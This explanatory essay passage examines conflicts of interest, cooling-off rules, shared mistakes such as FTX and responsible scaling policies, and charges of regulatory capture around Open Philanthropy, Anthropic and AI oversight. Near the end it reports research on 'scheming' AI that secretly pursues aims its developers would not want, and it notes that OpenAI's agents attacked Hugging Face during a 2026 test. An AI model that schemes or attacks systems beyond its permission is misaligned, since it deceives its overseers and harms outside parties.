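By October 2026, only one of Anthropic's four trustees had worked at GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. This makes the trust more independent but leaves it with less expertise in AI safety.

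### Cooling-off periods and closer checks

A waiting period between jobs is one obvious remedy. The SEC already seems to keep new reviewers away from companies their old firms audited, but only at first. The chance of being assigned one was 3% in a reviewer's first year and 25% by the second. Kubic and Toynbee found the effect strongest in the first three to five years, so a longer wait would make sense.

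Making officials wait years before they can work on matters involving their former companies would hinder the oversight of AI. If the government had kept Christiano away from his former companies for five years, he could not have tested OpenAI's models until early 2026 or Anthropic's until 2029. The institute made its first testing agreements with those two companies, so he might have had almost nothing to do in 2024.

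The simulations by Kalmenovitz and colleagues also suggest that waiting periods do little. They estimated that extending the federal restriction from one year to two would reduce leniency by 0.5%, partly because people can avoid the restriction by staying just below the salary limit. Doubling the chance that a lenient regulator gets caught and reprimanded would cut leniency by half, but it would also reduce the supply of recruits by 4.1%. Tabakovic and Wollmann likewise warn against concluding from their results that examiners should face limits on later jobs, since the prospect of a good job may attract talented people and make them work harder.

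Checking decisions is probably better than banning career moves. An agency could have a second team repeat some of its tests, or publish enough detail for others to find mistakes. Anthropic's rule against outside reviewers with ties to the company is another kind of check.

The supply of independent people depends partly on who pays them. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies influence regulation, and ten raised the capture of academic research. The paper recommends independent funding for AI research and advocacy, and more technical expertise in government. Open Philanthropy once looked like an independent funder, since its money came from Facebook and not from an AI company. Its donors' investment in Anthropic has made that independence harder to claim, and the next large donors may be Anthropic's own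 employees.

### Shared mistakes

People usually cite the collapse of FTX as an example of a mistake that spread through the group. Beckstead and MacAskill went to work at Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation despite reported warnings about his honesty, and others trusted him partly because these leaders seemed to trust him.

Outside investors also misjudged FTX, so shared background does not explain the whole failure. But the movement seems to have not acted on the warnings in large part because it habitually relied on the judgment of a few trusted people. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, survived because it had its own money.

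Responsible scaling policies are a better example for AI oversight. When one small group designs a safeguard and much of the industry adopts it, any flaw affects everyone at once. Karnofsky concedes that he and METR were too optimistic about these policies. Habryka had warned Anthropic employees that the promised security was unachievable, but, as with FTX, other people made the decision.

In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues tried to explain how such a group comes to think alike. They examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these turned several overlapping circles into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They imagine a student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*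 in a campus group, finds the forums, takes a job at a technology company to reduce the risks of AI, and keeps reading research on the forums. At each stage the student meets more people who already accept the main ideas.

Ahmed and colleagues think the community's ideas keep reaching public debate because its members work in companies, universities and policy organizations. They single out the FTX Future Fund for strengthening the community and its influence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their study to argue that, because the community relies so much on trust and reputation, its researchers should have to publish their materials and let outsiders check their claims.

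The study describes the community without testing whether its beliefs are true. It mostly leaves out parallel communities, so it cannot show whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keywords into AI safety, which includes alignment and catastrophic risk, and AI ethics, which includes bias and other present harms. They then mapped the co-authorships. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and only 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two.

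The study traces the technical agenda of AI safety to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Open Philanthropy's four advisers helped to write. That supports the idea that a few people shaped what a whole field works on. But the split between the two fields is less complete than the headline figure suggests, since 51% of authors with at least two papers in the sample had published work with keywords from both.

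People also disagree about interpretability, Chris Olah's field. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the surge of interest in one form of it "misguided", and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. According to Transformer, Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of this work. If Hendrycks is right, many young researchers went in the wrong direction because of what one company and its friends' foundations preferred. His criticism is also evidence that people in these circles do not all think alike, since Beckstead once worked for his organization.

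Transformer reports another warning, from researchers who compared studies of "scheming" AI, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers would not want, with the failed attempts to teach language to apes 50 years ago. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected scheming had written most of the papers that claimed to find it. The researchers' advice about rigor was sound. But the ties among these authors don't make their belief wrong, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

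The best argument for a tight group is that its members took transformative AI seriously when few other people did, and that they could work quickly. Ordinary academic review might well have discouraged their work and would certainly have slowed it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers far too long in this field. Hiring or funding someone you know is also quicker than checking a stranger.

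Members of the group disagree strongly about what to do. For example, Christiano's call for a halt to work on algorithms, which Constantin reported, conflicts with Karnofsky's reasoning for version 3 of Anthropic's policy. Members argue much less about whether very powerful AI is coming soon and might be catastrophic. The group is therefore better protected against a bad strategy than against a mistake in this shared view, although the view has held up well so far.

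### The charge of capture

Regulatory capture is when a special interest bends a regulator's decisions in its favor. Critics as different as the researcher Deborah Raji and Senator Ted Cruz have made some version of this charge against the group.

The accusation of capture does not fit the usual pattern very well. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly that capture by AI companies would produce weak rules or none, or rules that put some aims far above others. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* found that the most common industry narrative was that regulation stifles innovation. Open Philanthropy's grantees, by contrast, mostly asked for more rules on AI companies, including one that Open Philanthropy's donors partly owned. Raji's version of the accusation, that licensing would protect the leading labs, is the most plausible, because rules can hurt a company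 but hurt its smaller competitors more. But SB 53 fits her theory poorly, since it gave developers with lower revenue lighter duties.

A milder form of regulatory capture fits better. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that capture can happen without corruption, because regulators find it hard not to defer to companies that know more than they do. SB 53 and version 3 of Anthropic's policy both leave a lot to the developer's judgment. People who have worked in the labs may find such arrangements more natural than others would.

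The same paper uses the danger of capture to argue against having any central AI regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns more generally that hasty technology laws invite capture, and cites work on the bias that comes with hiring from industry. Both arguments rest on features of AI that have nothing to do with Open Philanthropy, such as fast change and the companies' superior knowledge, so opponents of regulation would have had a capture argument even without the ties between these people.

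It is hard to show that the charge weakened any particular law. California's legislators cut the fines in SB 53, but nothing in the bill's record connects the cut to Beckstead's past. The Trump administration fought similar bills elsewhere because it opposed state regulation of AI in general, and it kept Christiano at CAISI despite its attacks on effective altruists. In Washington the charge probably damaged reputations more than it changed votes, though lawmakers who quietly avoided the subject would have left no evidence.

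The group left itself more open to the accusation than it had to. The Secure AI Project does not name its donors, and Moskovitz and Tuna have not named the nonprofit that holds their Anthropic shares. They may have good reasons, but it is easier to disclose a tie at the start than to explain it later, and a critic who finds one undisclosed tie will reasonably wonder about others.

The clearest loss to oversight came from an effort to avoid a conflict of interest. Muehlhauser gave up his seat on Anthropic's board because it conflicted with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy. This made the advocacy easier to defend, but the board lost a director who had spent more than a decade on AI risk.
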